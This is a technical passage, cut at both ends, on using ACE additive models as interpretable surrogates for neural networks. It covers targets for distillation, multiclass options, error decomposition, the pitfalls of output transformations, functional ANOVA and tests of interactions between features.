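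An ACE student would probably perform worse with such a gap. It would estimate θ only over the low logits that other digits receive for class 3, so it would have no basis for converting a larger sum into a logit.

### 3. Record the teacher's outputs

The analyst first switches off any randomness left over from training, such as dropout, which disables units at random. For a regression network, the target is the predicted value. For a classifier, the target can be the predicted class (a hard label), the probability or the logit.

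Hard labels discard the most information. *Distilling Task-Specific Knowledge from BERT into Simple Neural Networks* (2019) gives the example of classifying sentences as positive or negative, where some are strongly one or the other and some are nearly neutral, but the label doesn't distinguish them. A two-valued label also leaves ACE no choice of θ, because a function of two values is fixed, except for its sign, once it has mean 0 and variance 1. ACE then reduces to an ordinary additive fit to the labels.

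Probabilities keep the uncertainty but compress it near 0 and 1. Suppose that each of two features adds 3 to the logit when present:

| Features present | Logit | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | 0.500 |
| One | 3 | 0.953 |
| Both | 6 | 0.998 |

The logit is exactly additive, but on the probability scale the first feature adds 0.453 and the second only 0.045, so an additive model of the probability has to approximate an interaction that is absent from the logit. The compression also affects how much each error counts. Overestimating the logit by 1 raises the probability by 0.231 when the logit is 0, but by only 0.0016 when it is 6. A least-squares fit to probabilities therefore weights the first error about 22,000 times as heavily as the second, while a fit to logits weights them equally.

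Ba and Caruana found that students trained by least squares on logits did better than those trained by least squares on probabilities or by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

For ACE with two classes, the choice between logits and probabilities as the target matters less in principle. The logit is a one-to-one function of the probability, so θ can undo the compression, and the highest attainable correlation is the same for both targets. In practice, θ would have to bend very sharply near 0 and 1, where a smoother tends to flatten it. Single-precision arithmetic also rounds the probability to exactly 1 for every logit above about 17.3, and no transformation can then separate these cases.

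One argument against matching logits exactly, made by Hinton and colleagues, is that the teacher's own training barely constrains very negative logits, so they may be mostly noise. Hinton's group trained students on probabilities computed after dividing the logits by a constant greater than 1, called the *temperature*. Training at high temperatures is nearly the same as matching logits, while training at lower temperatures largely ignores the very negative ones. A digit-recognising student with at least 300 units in each of its two layers did about equally well at any temperature above 8. With only 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 were clearly better.

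An ACE model is also a restricted student, so extreme logits could distort its curves. The analyst can give cases with extreme logits less weight, which *acepack* allows. Logits still seem the best default, especially for describing the network over its whole range.

A different approach keeps the true labels as targets and uses the teacher only to select or weight the training cases. *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022) calls this *sample selection*. ACE could use such weights, but the result would be a model of the outcomes, not a surrogate for the network.

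### 4. Fit ACE

The analyst runs ACE on the network's inputs and recorded outputs as if they were ordinary data. Breiman and Friedman estimated that the running time is proportional to the number of variables times the number of cases. In 1982, ACE took 12 seconds to run on the Boston housing data on an IBM mainframe. Fitting a surrogate with the same number of variables and 100,000 query points would take about 200 times as much work, which is little for a modern computer.

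By default, *acepack* uses a loose threshold for changes in R² and runs at most 20 iterations. When the two largest eigenvalues are close, the analyst may need to change both settings.

### 5. Turn the fit back into predictions

The package returns the transformed values only at the points used for fitting. Its documentation describes functions for summarising, printing and plotting a fit, but none for predicting new cases, so the analyst has to interpolate between the fitted points. Breiman and Friedman suggested storing each smooth curve as a cubic spline made of a few cubic polynomials joined smoothly.

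To predict a new case, the analyst reads each feature's contribution from its curve, adds the contributions and applies the inverse of θ, which requires θ to be monotone. If the target was a logit, the analyst then converts the result into a probability. The curves are defined only within the range of the query points, so outside that range the analyst must either assume how they continue or make no prediction.

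### 6. Test fidelity on held-out points

The R² from ACE measures fit to the transformed output on the points used for fitting, so the analyst should also compare the student's predictions with the teacher's outputs on new inputs, using the original scale. Tan and colleagues used the root-mean-square error between the student's and the teacher's logits. For a classifier, it also helps to count how often both models predict the same class, since an error of 1 in the logit may change the decision when the logit is near 0 but not when it is 6.

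The test inputs should resemble the cases the analyst cares about, even if the fitting inputs were synthetic. When the query points are altered copies of real cases, all copies of one case should be in the same set, either fitting or test. Otherwise the test set contains near-duplicates of the fitting points, and measured fidelity is too high.

In pseudocode, the whole procedure is:

```
x, z           = query points, teacher's outputs
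x_test, z_test = new query points, teacher's outputs

theta  = standardise(z)
phi[k] = 0 for every feature k
repeat until R² settles:
    repeat until R² settles:
        for each feature k:
            rest   = theta - sum of phi[j] over all j except k
            phi[k] = centre(smooth rest against x[k])
    theta = standardise(smooth sum of phi against z)

predict(new x) = inverse_theta(sum of phi[k](new x[k]))
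fidelity error = RMSE(predict(x_test), z_test)
```

### Networks with several classes

A classifier with K classes computes K logits, z₁ to z_K, and the *softmax* function converts them into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Ba and Caruana noted that the logits (10, 20, 30) and (−10, 0, 10) give identical predictions. They saw this as a reason to train on logits, because the difference reveals something about how the teacher models the two cases internally. When Hinton and colleagues compared distillation with logit matching, they assumed logits that average zero for each case, which removes this offset. Centring the logits seems better for a surrogate meant to explain predictions, because the student then doesn't have to fit an offset that affects no prediction.

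The most direct approach is to fit one ACE model per class. If an additive student has its own curves for each class, least squares splits into K independent problems, so there is little reason to expect separate fits to do worse than a joint one. Decision trees are different because a joint tree uses the same branches for every class. Liu, Wang and Matwin (2018), in *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation*, trained a single tree on all the logits together. They expected separate trees to do worse because separate trees ignore dependencies among the classes.

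Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models*, compared one jointly trained GAM with separate yes-or-no GAMs whose probabilities they rescaled to sum to 1. The models learned from true labels, not from a teacher. The joint model had higher balanced accuracy, which is the share of each class predicted correctly, averaged over the classes, on four of the five data sets, including diabetes records (0.428 against 0.332). But the joint model used trees and the separate ones used splines, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of joint training.

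Separate curves for each class are also easy to misread. Suppose three classes start with equal logits, and a change in one feature adds 1 to class A's logit, 3 to B's and nothing to C's. The curve for A rises, but the probability of A falls from 0.33 to 0.11. For one toy problem, Zhang and colleagues drew six sets of curves that gave identical predictions, though some rose, some fell and some oscillated. They developed a way to make the curves follow the direction of the probabilities without changing any prediction.

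Their method relies on every logit being a plain sum of curves. If ACE estimates a separate θ for each class, the sums are on different scales, and adding the same function to every class's curves changes the predictions. Restricting each θ to a straight line solves this, but prevents ACE from transforming the output nonlinearly.

Alternatively, all the classes can share one set of feature curves. Breiman and Friedman outlined an extension of ACE to several outputs, which minimises

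E[(Σₖθₖ(Yₖ) − Σᵢφᵢ(Xᵢ))²]

with the variance of the summed output transformations fixed at 1. The feature curves then produce a single number per case, which generally cannot determine K separate logits. One number may be enough when the classes have a natural order, such as low, medium and high risk. ACE can also take the predicted class as a categorical output and assign a score to each class, but this returns to hard labels.

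The infant-mortality data that Zhang and colleagues used have 12 classes and 85 features. For a problem of that size, the options compare as follows:

| Approach | Feature curves | Output transformations | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One ACE model per class | 1,020 | 12 | Too many curves to read, on different scales |
| Shared curves for all logits | 85 | 12 | One sum cannot determine 12 logits |
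| Predicted class as output | 85 | 1 list of 12 scores | Loses the teacher's uncertainty |

### Estimation error and error of form

A surrogate can differ from its teacher for two reasons. *Estimation error* arises because the analyst fits the curves to a limited number of points. *Error of form* arises because the teacher's function is not a sum of curves, so even the best possible curves would miss part of it.

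For an additive student with no output transformation, the two errors separate exactly. Let f be the teacher's function, a the best additive approximation to it, and r = f − a the remainder. If â is the fitted student, its expected squared error on new points from the same distribution is

E[(f − â)²] = E[r²] + E[(a − â)²]

The first term on the right is the error of form and the second is the estimation error. The cross term is zero because r averages zero at every value of every feature, which makes it uncorrelated with any sum of curves. Noisy outcomes would add a third term, but a teacher's outputs contain no noise.

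More query points reduce the second term but leave the first unchanged. The remainder r still acts like noise during fitting because it scatters the points around each curve, and more points help average out that scatter. For ACE, the error separates in the same way on the transformed scale, where the error of form is 1 − ρ*². Estimating θ can lower this error, even to zero in the earlier example of x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, but cannot lower it for the two coins.

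Simulations by Tan and colleagues show how much error an additive form can cause. They trained a network on 50,000 samples from a sum of curves, and their additive students matched the network with a root-mean-square error of 0.07 to 0.08. When they added three interaction terms to the function and trained a new network, the students' error rose to 0.35.

Almost all of that error is error of form. One of the new terms was x₁x₂, with both features drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. At any fixed x₁ the product averages zero over x₂, and vice versa, so no pair of curves can capture any of it. Its root-mean-square size is 1/3. Including the parts of the other two terms that no curves can capture brings the total to about 0.34, leaving very little for extra query points to remove. (This calculation uses the target function, which the network only approximates.)

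The analyst can tell the two errors apart by repeatedly doubling the number of query points and measuring the error on held-out points. Once that error stops falling, what remains is mostly error of form, provided that the algorithm has converged and the smoother can follow the curves. A smoother with a fixed span can fail to follow them. For example, a window that always covers 30% of the cases is as wide with a million points as with a thousand, so it flattens a sharp bend just as much.

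## What transforming the output gains and loses

ACE can sometimes reduce an additive student's error of form by transforming the output. But it chooses θ to make the transformed output easy to fit, and it can do this by discarding information about the original output. Three examples, small enough to check by hand, show when the transformation helps and when it only appears to.

### A product that becomes a sum

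The earlier house price, floor area times a local rate, is a product of two positive inputs, y = x₁x₂. Logarithms turn it into a sum:

log y = log x₁ + log x₂

If θ and both feature curves are logarithms, shifted and scaled to meet ACE's constraints, the fit is exact, and the analyst can invert θ to recover y from the sum.

The gain depends on how much the inputs vary relative to their average. If the inputs are independent with mean μ and variance σ², the best additive model of y itself is μx₁ + μx₂ − μ². It misses the term (x₁ − μ)(x₂ − μ), which accounts for a share σ²/(2μ² + σ²) of the variance of y. This share is 1/7, or about 14%, for inputs uniform between 0 and 1. For inputs uniform between 1 and 3 it is only 4%, so taking the logarithm gains little.

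The same reasoning covers any teacher of the form y = G(φ₁(x₁) + … + φₚ(xₚ)), where G is strictly increasing, because ACE can use the inverse of G as θ. *Nonparametric modeling and spatiotemporal dynamical systems* tests this on y = exp(x₁ + x₂²), with a little noise added to the output and to both features. ACE recovered the logarithm for y, the straight line for x₁ and the parabola for x₂, with some distortion at the smallest outputs. It also gave a nearly flat curve to a third feature unrelated to the output. The correlation between θ(y) and the sum of the transformed features was about 0.98. An additive model of y itself would leave roughly 40% of the variance unexplained, even without the noise.

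Transforming the output makes the curves harder to read. On a logarithmic scale, a rise of 0.69 in any curve doubles the output, which adds 100 to an output of 100 and 1,000 to an output of 1,000. *Transform-Both-Sides Regression*, a set of course notes on ACE and related methods, points out that a feature's effect in the original units depends on the values at which the analyst holds the other features.

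### A perfect fit that loses the sign

Now let x₁ and x₂ be independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The logarithm of a negative number is undefined, but log|y| = log|x₁| + log|x₂| still holds whenever neither input is zero. Each log|xᵢ| has mean −1 and variance 1, so ACE's constraints are met by

θ(y) = (log|y| + 2)/√2 and φᵢ(xᵢ) = (log|xᵢ| + 1)/√2

The sum of the curves equals θ(y) exactly, and ACE's R² is 1.

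Breiman and Friedman tested their method on this function with 200 simulated cases. The estimated curves had the right shape except near zero, where the smoother could not follow the logarithm's steep drop. They considered the result a success, and it is a successful description of how the three variables are related.

The sum of the transformed inputs is useless as a surrogate because it predicts y no better than a constant does. The inputs (0.5, 0.4) and (−0.5, 0.4) give the same sum, but their outputs are 0.2 and −0.2. Both signs are equally likely at every value of the sum, so E[y | sum] is 0 everywhere. Predicting 0 gives a mean squared error of 1/9, the entire variance of y.

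No other θ would recover the output's sign, because the sign depends on an interaction that transforming the output cannot remove. At a given x₁, the output is uniform between −|x₁| and |x₁|, so its distribution is the same for x₁ and −x₁. The best curve therefore has the same height at both points for any θ, and the sum carries no information about the sign.

### When every output is different

If a teacher gives a different output for every combination of discrete features, an unsmoothed θ can be any function of the inputs, which is what made the perfect fit possible in the earlier overfitting example. It can even depend on one feature alone. Take a teacher with two binary features:

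| x₁ | x₂ | Output | θ from x₁ alone | θ from x₂ alone | θ from both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1.41 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |

Each version of θ is exactly a sum of feature curves, so all three have an R² of 1. Yet x₁ alone predicts only 2% of the output's variance, and x₂ alone predicts 98%. Infinitely many other solutions are also perfect, because any weighted sum of the two features works after rescaling.

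When the averages are exact, the starting point determines which of these solutions ACE returns. The first update of θ matches the ordinary additive fit exactly, so the algorithm stops there. The feature curves are those of the ordinary additive model, up to scale.

That is a good answer in this example, with x₁ adding 1.5 and x₂ adding 10.5. But ACE would also give an R² of 1 if the additive model were poor. In the overfitting example, where the outputs were 0, 1, 1.1 and 0.1, the ordinary additive model has a flat curve for x₁ and a rise of 0.1 for x₂, and explains 1% of the variance.

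Buja and Kass described a similar problem for a single feature that always equals the output, where any non-constant θ gives a perfect correlation if φ is the same function. They thought this example too extreme to matter much for data analysis, but surrogates are more exposed to it because a network's outputs contain no noise. Buja and Kass were more concerned about data that approximately satisfy several additive equations at once. With ACE, several versions of θ can fit equally well even if the features are unrelated, whereas ordinary linear regression has several equally good sets of coefficients only if the features are related.

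Smoothing θ rules out many of these solutions, but not those in which θ rises and falls slowly enough for the smoother to follow.

### Why ACE's R² does not measure fidelity

ACE's R² refers to θ(y), whereas fidelity concerns y. The corresponding measure on the original scale is

fidelity R² = 1 − E[(y − ŷ)²] / Var(y)

where ŷ is the student's prediction. The two can differ as much as possible:

| Teacher | ACE's R² | Best fidelity R² from the sum |
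| --- | --- | --- |
| x₁x₂, inputs between 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁x₂, inputs between −1 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Outputs 0, 1, 10, 12, using x₁ alone | 1 | 0.02 |
| Outputs 0, 1, 1.1, 0.1, as ACE fits them | 1 | 0.01 |

*Optimal Estimation of Slope Vector in High-dimensional Linear Transformation Model* (2016), citing Buja, calls ACE more a method of multivariate analysis than of regression. This seems fair, because ACE treats the output and the features alike, except that the feature curves are summed, and it searches for any strong relation between them.

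This can lead ACE to ignore a useful feature. Domanovitz and Erez (2019), in *On the Importance of Asymmetry and Monotonicity Constraints in Maximal Correlation Analysis*, simulated an output Y spread evenly between 0 and 1. One feature was the remainder of Y after division by 0.2, with little noise, and the other was Y³, with much more noise. ACE produced a θ that rises and falls with the remainder, and gave almost no weight to the second feature. Yet even without noise, the remainder explains only 4% of the variance of Y, because each remainder is consistent with five values of Y, spaced 0.2 apart.

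Even a strictly increasing θ does not make the two measures equal. If θ is the logarithm, an error of 0.1 in the sum changes the prediction by about 10%, or about 1 when the output is 10 and about 100 when it is 1,000. A surrogate for a network that predicts house prices could fit log prices very closely and still miss the prices of the most expensive houses by large amounts.

### Converting the sum back into an output

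θ can be inverted only if it is strictly increasing or strictly decreasing. Even then, inversion fails when the sum of the transformed inputs falls outside the range of θ, unless the analyst clips the sum to the nearest end of that range.

When the fit is imperfect, inversion also does not give the average output. If the errors on the transformed scale have a median of zero, it estimates the median of y. For example, if θ is the logarithm and the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average of y is about 13% higher than the inverted value. *Transform-Both-Sides Regression* describes a correction by Duan (1983), the *smearing estimator*, which adds each observed error to the sum, inverts the results and averages them. This assumes that the errors have the same distribution at every value of the sum. A surrogate's errors come from interactions, and there is no particular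 reason to expect these to be equally large everywhere.

The alternative is to estimate E[y | Σφᵢ] by smoothing the teacher's outputs against the sums. This works for any θ, and no function of the sum has a smaller expected squared error than this conditional expectation. The smoothed curve also shows the failures above. For the product with inputs between −1 and 1, it would be flat at about zero.

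Direct smoothing therefore seems the better default when the aim is fidelity, but it has two drawbacks. First, the fitted curve may rise in some places and fall in others, so an increase in a feature's curve can lower the prediction. Second, with discrete inputs, every combination of features may have a different sum. A smoother narrow enough to treat each sum separately would then reproduce every output in the fitting set by acting as a lookup table. For twenty binary features, the complete table would have over a million entries, and the feature curves would not explain any of them.

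### Requiring θ to be monotone

Statisticians have disagreed about whether to require θ to be monotone. *Monotone Regression Splines in Action* (Ramsay, 1988) used monotone curves for both outputs and features. Hastie and Tibshirani replied that the constraint made sense for the output, because prediction requires it, but not for the features. Breiman doubted that it was worth imposing at all. He argued that a transformation that changes direction can reveal something interesting, and that if the right one is monotone, ACE will come close to it anyway. The example with the remainder is evidence against the second part of his argument. A monotone θ was available and would have been more useful, but ACE returned a different one because it gave a higher correlation.

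To make θ monotone, Domanovitz and Erez changed one step of ACE. After averaging the sums at each output, their algorithm replaces the averages with the closest non-decreasing sequence. This step, called *isotonic regression*, averages neighbours that are out of order, so 1, 3, 2 and 4 become 1, 2.5, 2.5 and 4. The algorithm then rescales θ as before and leaves the feature curves unconstrained. The correlation rises at each iteration, so it converges, but they did not prove that the algorithm reaches the best monotone solution.

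In the simulation, the modified algorithm used the noisy Y³ instead of the remainder. The correlation fell to about the level that Y³ reaches alone, but the analyst could recover Y from θ.

Isotonic regression tends to produce flat steps, which cannot be inverted. *The Monotone Smoothing of Scatterplots* (Friedman and Tibshirani, 1983) combined it with local averaging to get a smoother curve, but smoothing does not help when the best monotone θ is mostly flat. In an example from Domanovitz and Erez, Y is uniform between −10 and 10, and the feature equals Y when Y is above 9 and is unrelated noise otherwise. A θ that is constant up to 9 and rises after that gives a correlation of 1, although the feature predicts only about 14% of the variance of Y.

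Requiring θ to be monotone also doesn't help for the product with inputs between −1 and 1. Let θ be y² for positive outputs and zero for negative ones, shifted and scaled as usual. This θ never decreases as y increases, and the feature curves explain 29% of its variance, but the best prediction of y from their sum is still zero. So even a monotone version of ACE can produce a moderate R² for a surrogate with no fidelity.

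Domanovitz and Erez proposed a stronger constraint that keeps the slope of θ between κ and 1/κ, for some κ between 0 and 1. At κ = 1, θ is a straight line and the model is an ordinary additive one, while at κ = 0, θ only has to be monotone. They knew of no simple way to enforce the limits exactly, so they adjusted θ after each update to keep it from becoming too flat or too steep. A large κ limits what the transformation can gain, while a small one may put too much weight on regions that are easy to fit.

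A minimum slope of κ guarantees some fidelity, because inverting θ then magnifies an error by at most 1/κ, as long as the sum stays within the range of θ. With κ = 0.1 this guarantee is weak. If y and θ(y) both have variance 1, an R² of 0.99 means a typical error of 0.1 on the transformed scale, which could become a full standard deviation of y. Guaranteeing a typical error of at most a tenth of a standard deviation requires an R² of 0.9999.

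### Stabilising the variance

Tibshirani's method, *additivity and variance stabilisation* (AVAS), chooses θ by a different rule. It fits the feature curves much as ACE does, but selects the θ that makes the errors equally spread at all levels of the prediction. If the variance of Y is V(u) when its mean is u, a transformation h multiplies the standard deviation by roughly its slope, h′(u). The spread is constant if the slope is proportional to 1/√V(u), so

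h(t) = ∫ᵗ 1/√V(u) du

If the standard deviation grows in proportion to the mean, for instance, h is a logarithm.

*Robust Transformations for Multiple Regression via Additivity and Variance Stabilization* (Riani, Atkinson and Corbellini, 2023) sets out the steps of AVAS. AVAS standardises the output and fits the feature curves by backfitting. It then sorts the errors by predicted value, smooths their logarithms to estimate how the spread changes, and integrates the reciprocal of the spread to get the new θ. These steps repeat until R² settles. Because the reciprocal is always positive, θ always increases with the output, so AVAS cannot choose log|y| for an output that takes both signs.

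AVAS can work well with noisy data. *Transform-Both-Sides Regression* applies it to 400 simulated cases in which the logarithm of the output is additive. The estimated θ was close to a logarithm, and R² was 0.46, or 0.435 after a correction for overfitting. A conventional regression using the correct logarithm had an R² of 0.468.

Fitting a surrogate is a less natural use of AVAS, because the surrogate's errors are the teacher's interactions, not noise. For y = x₁x₂ with inputs between 0 and 1, the errors of the first additive fit are (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½), and their spread is the same at equal distances above and below the middle prediction. The first AVAS update therefore bends both ends of θ in the same way, whereas a logarithm is steep at the low end and flat at the high end. Later rounds might correct this, but AVAS can equalise the spread of the interactions without removing them.

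AVAS is also sensitive to outliers. In a simulation with 151 cases, eight of them outliers, Riani and colleagues found that standard AVAS distorted a sine-shaped curve and reached an R² of 0.884. Their robust version recovered the sine and reached 0.998, partly because it set aside nine cases as outliers. Setting cases aside has the same drawback for a surrogate as it does with ACE.

### Fixing θ in advance

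The simplest remedy is to choose θ beforehand and let the algorithm estimate only the feature curves. If θ only centres and scales the output, ACE's R² is the fidelity R² on the fitting points. For the product with inputs between −1 and 1, this R² would be close to zero, as it should be. However, the analyst may choose a poor θ and lose the gain that ACE offers.

An analyst can also use ACE to help choose the transformation. Breiman and Friedman recommended looking for a familiar shape in the plot of θ, then running ACE again with θ fixed to the corresponding formula. An earlier analysis of the Boston housing data had used the logarithm of the price, but their plots suggested that the logarithm was too severe and that a very mild transformation would be enough.

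They compared the two runs by the share of the variance of θ(y) left unexplained. A surrogate should be compared with an ordinary additive model of the untransformed output, using held-out errors in the teacher's original units. An estimated θ that raises ACE's R² without reducing those errors only makes the curves harder to read.

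## Why interactions between features limit accuracy

Querying the teacher at more points cannot remove the error caused by the student's restricted form. For an additive student fitted to the teacher's untransformed output, this error consists of the teacher's interactions between features, and a standard decomposition gives its exact size.

### Main effects and interactions

The *functional ANOVA* (short for analysis of variance) splits a function into a constant, a term for each feature, a term for each pair of features, and so on:

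f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

When the features are independent, each term is an average of f minus all the simpler terms:

f₀ = E[f]

fᵢ(xᵢ) = E[f | xᵢ] − f₀

fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) = E[f | xᵢ, xⱼ] − fᵢ(xᵢ) − fⱼ(xⱼ) − f₀

The one-feature terms are the *main effects*, and the terms with two or more features are interactions. Twelve features give 4,096 terms, only twelve of which are main effects.

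The subtractions matter because the way a formula is written doesn't reliably show how much interaction it contains. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ seems to have two main effects and an interaction, but it equals (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂) − 1, which seems to have no main effects. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) uses examples like this to show that one function can have several contradictory descriptions. The functional ANOVA gives a single description, in which interactions contain only what no smaller set of features can explain.

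The interaction's share of the variance still depends on the distribution of the inputs. If x₁ and x₂ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the interaction is x₁x₂ and accounts for a third of the variance. If they are fair binary features, as in the earlier worked example, the interaction is (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½) and accounts for 5%.

### The fidelity an additive student must lose

With independent features, the terms are uncorrelated with each other, so their variances add up to the variance of f. An additive student can reproduce the constant and all the main effects. It can reproduce none of the interactions, which together form the remainder r that no sum of curves can capture. If θ is linear, the highest possible fidelity is

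R² = Σ Var(fᵢ) / Var(f)

and the student must lose the interactions' share of the variance.

Engineers who study computer simulations call these quantities *Sobol' indices*. *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021) explains that a feature's first-order index measures its main effect, while its total index also includes all its interactions with other features. The R² above is the sum of the first-order indices, so an analyst can estimate the limit by querying the teacher before fitting a student.

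When features are dependent, an additive student can have higher fidelity than the interactions' share of the variance suggests. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) describes the terms in this case as only *hierarchically orthogonal*. An interaction is still uncorrelated with any function of one of its own features, but it may be correlated with a feature outside the interaction. In the earlier example of two fair coins, the teacher's output is pure interaction. If we add a third feature that the teacher ignores but that equals the output in 90% of cases, an additive student can reach an R² of 0.64 using only that feature's curve. Its explanation is still wrong, because it is based on a feature the teacher doesn't use.

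### AND and XOR

AND and XOR, two functions of fair, independent binary features, show how much the loss can vary. AND is 1 only when both features are 1. XOR, the function in the coin example, is 1 when exactly one feature is 1.

| x₁ | x₂ | AND | Best additive fit | XOR | Best additive fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
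| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/2 |

The average of AND is 1/4. The average is 0 when x₁ = 0 and 1/2 when x₁ = 1, so the curve for x₁ is −1/4 at 0 and +1/4 at 1, and the curve for x₂ is the same. Each curve has a variance of 1/16, and AND has a variance of 3/16, so the two curves together give R² = (1/16 + 1/16) / (3/16) = 2/3.

The remainder is +1/4 when the features match and −1/4 when they differ, which is XOR with its sign and scale changed. Lengerich and colleagues show that OR has the same interaction as AND but with the opposite sign, so an additive fit to OR also has an R² of 2/3.

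The additive fit to AND classifies all four cases correctly with a threshold at 1/2, so comparing only the classes would not reveal that its scores are wrong. Every score is off by 1/4, which is large for an output with a standard deviation of 0.43, and one score is negative, which is impossible for a probability.

The average of XOR is 1/2 at every value of x₁ and at every value of x₂, so the fitted curves are flat and R² is 0. Transforming the output doesn't help, because ACE has no choice of θ when the output takes only two values, as with hard labels.

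No transformation θ of the output improves ACE's R² for AND or XOR, but the analyst can still recover AND by smoothing the teacher's outputs against the sums of the transformed inputs. The output is 1 at the highest sum and 0 at the other two, so the smoothed predictions are exact. This doesn't work for XOR because all four cases have the same sum.

Class agreement is even less informative when one class is rare. For an AND of k fair binary features, the best additive fit has

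R² = k / (2ᵏ − 1)

which is 0.43 for three features and about 0.01 for ten. With ten features, the highest prediction is 11/1,024, so a threshold at 1/2 puts every case in class 0. The student then agrees with the teacher in 99.9% of cases while explaining 1% of the variance, and it misses the only case in which the teacher's output is 1. Lowering the threshold to 10/1,024 would make every class correct without improving the scores.

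### When some θ makes a function additive

A transformation of the output helps when an interaction comes only from the scale of the output, as with the logarithm of a product. Radó (1959), in *Functional equations characterizing nomograms with three rectilinear scales*, worked out exactly when this is possible for two features. A nomogram is a printed calculating chart, on which a ruler laid across two scales gives the answer on a third. Such a chart with straight scales can represent a function f(u, v) only if

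θ(f(u, v)) = φ₁(u) + φ₂(v)

for some strictly monotone θ, φ₁ and φ₂. This is also the condition for a perfect ACE fit with an invertible θ and monotone feature curves.

For smooth functions, Radó cites a test due to Saint-Robert:

∂²/∂u∂v log(fᵤ / fᵥ) = 0

Here fᵤ and fᵥ are the slopes of f with respect to u and v. If f has the required form, changing the output scale multiplies both slopes by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. This leaves a function of u divided by a function of v, whose logarithm is additive. The product uv passes because its ratio is v/u, but u² + uv fails because its ratio is (2u + v)/u, whose logarithm is not additive.

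Radó also gave tests that need no derivatives, for functions that are continuous and strictly monotone in each feature. In one of them, known as the Thomsen condition, the two equalities

f(u₁, v₂) = f(u₂, v₁) and f(u₁, v₃) = f(u₃, v₁)

must always imply

f(u₂, v₃) = f(u₃, v₂)

Writing the first two equalities as sums of φ₁ and φ₂ and subtracting one from the other shows why. Radó proved the converse by constructing the curves on a grid of points, then repeatedly refining the grid. The condition guarantees that the values assigned to the grid points never conflict.

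For u² + uv, take u = 1, 2, 3 and v = 1, 5, 11. Then f(1, 5) = f(2, 1) = 6 and f(1, 11) = f(3, 1) = 12, but f(2, 11) = 26 and f(3, 5) = 24. An exact θ would have to give 24 and 26 the same value, so no strictly monotone θ works. The tests show only whether a perfect fit exists. ACE may still fit the function well, since a function that narrowly fails the tests may have a correlation close to 1.

A simpler test uses the corners of a rectangle. Choose two values of one feature, a and a′, and two settings of the other features, b and b′, and compute

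D = f(a′, b) − f(a, b)

D′ = f(a′, b′) − f(a, b′)

If D and D′ have opposite signs, no strictly monotone θ can make f additive. If one did, changing a to a′ would shift θ(f) by the same amount in both settings, so D and D′ would have the same sign.

*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) describes a related rule in psychology, which it traces to a 1978 article by Geoff Loftus. In an experiment with two factors and two conditions on each, a monotone change of scale can remove an interaction if neither factor's effect reverses direction, but not if one does. In the paper's example of a 100 km drive, going from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but going from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. The starting speed and the increase interact when the outcome is travel time, but not when it is speed.

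XOR fails the rectangle test because raising x₁ from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the output when x₂ = 0 and subtracts 1 when x₂ = 1. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* describes the same pattern in genetics, where a variant could increase a trait in one environment and decrease it in another. Changing the trait's scale while keeping its values in order cannot remove this reversal.

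AND is a borderline case, because x₁ has no effect when x₂ = 0 and a positive effect when x₂ = 1. But a network trained on AND rarely outputs exact zeros and ones. Its logit might be −6 + 4x₁ + 4x₂, which gives probabilities of 0.002, 0.119, 0.119 and 0.881. These probabilities give the same classes as AND and contain an interaction, but the logits are exactly additive.

A function can pass the rectangle test everywhere even if no suitable θ exists. For positive inputs, u² + uv passes because it rises with both features on every rectangle, but no θ makes it additive. Failing the test rules out only monotone transformations. For example, the product of two inputs between −1 and 1 fails, but the logarithm of its absolute value is additive, though it loses the product's sign.

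### Measuring interactions in a trained network

Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, uses the same four corners to measure how far a network is from additive. The method takes two inputs, x and x̃, and swaps the value of feature i between them:

Qᵢ = f(x) − f(x with x̃ᵢ) − f(x̃ with xᵢ) + f(x̃)

Suppose a network calculates house prices, in thousands, by multiplying floor area by a local rate. A house of 100 square metres at a rate of 2 and one of 50 square metres at a rate of 4 both cost 200. Swapping their areas changes the prices to 100 and 400, so Q = 200 − 100 − 400 + 200 = −100. If we use the logarithms of the prices instead, Q is zero.

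Q is the difference between D and D′, so the same four outputs also show whether a monotone θ could remove the interaction. In the house example, the larger area raises the price at both rates, and the logarithm removes the interaction.

Di Cecco proves that when the features can occur in every combination, Q is zero for all pairs of inputs and all features if and only if the function is additive. When the features are independent, the average of Qᵢ² is four times the variance of all the interaction terms that include feature i. This average is 1 for XOR and 1/4 for AND.

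For many networks, Q can detect interactions that a more obvious measure, the mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ, misses. The units in these networks compute piecewise-linear functions, so the network is linear within each piece and the derivative is zero almost everywhere. The interactions come from changes in slope at the boundaries between pieces, and Q can detect them because its four points may fall on different pieces.

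Di Cecco also used Q in training by adding λ times the average of Q² to the usual squared error. A larger λ pushes the network towards additivity. The main experiment used data on 20,433 areas of California, with eight features and the median house value in units of $100,000. The networks had one hidden layer of 64 units, and each result is an average of three runs.

| λ | Average Q² | Squared error on test data |
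| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.855 | 0.370 |
| 0.1 | 0.073 | 0.378 |
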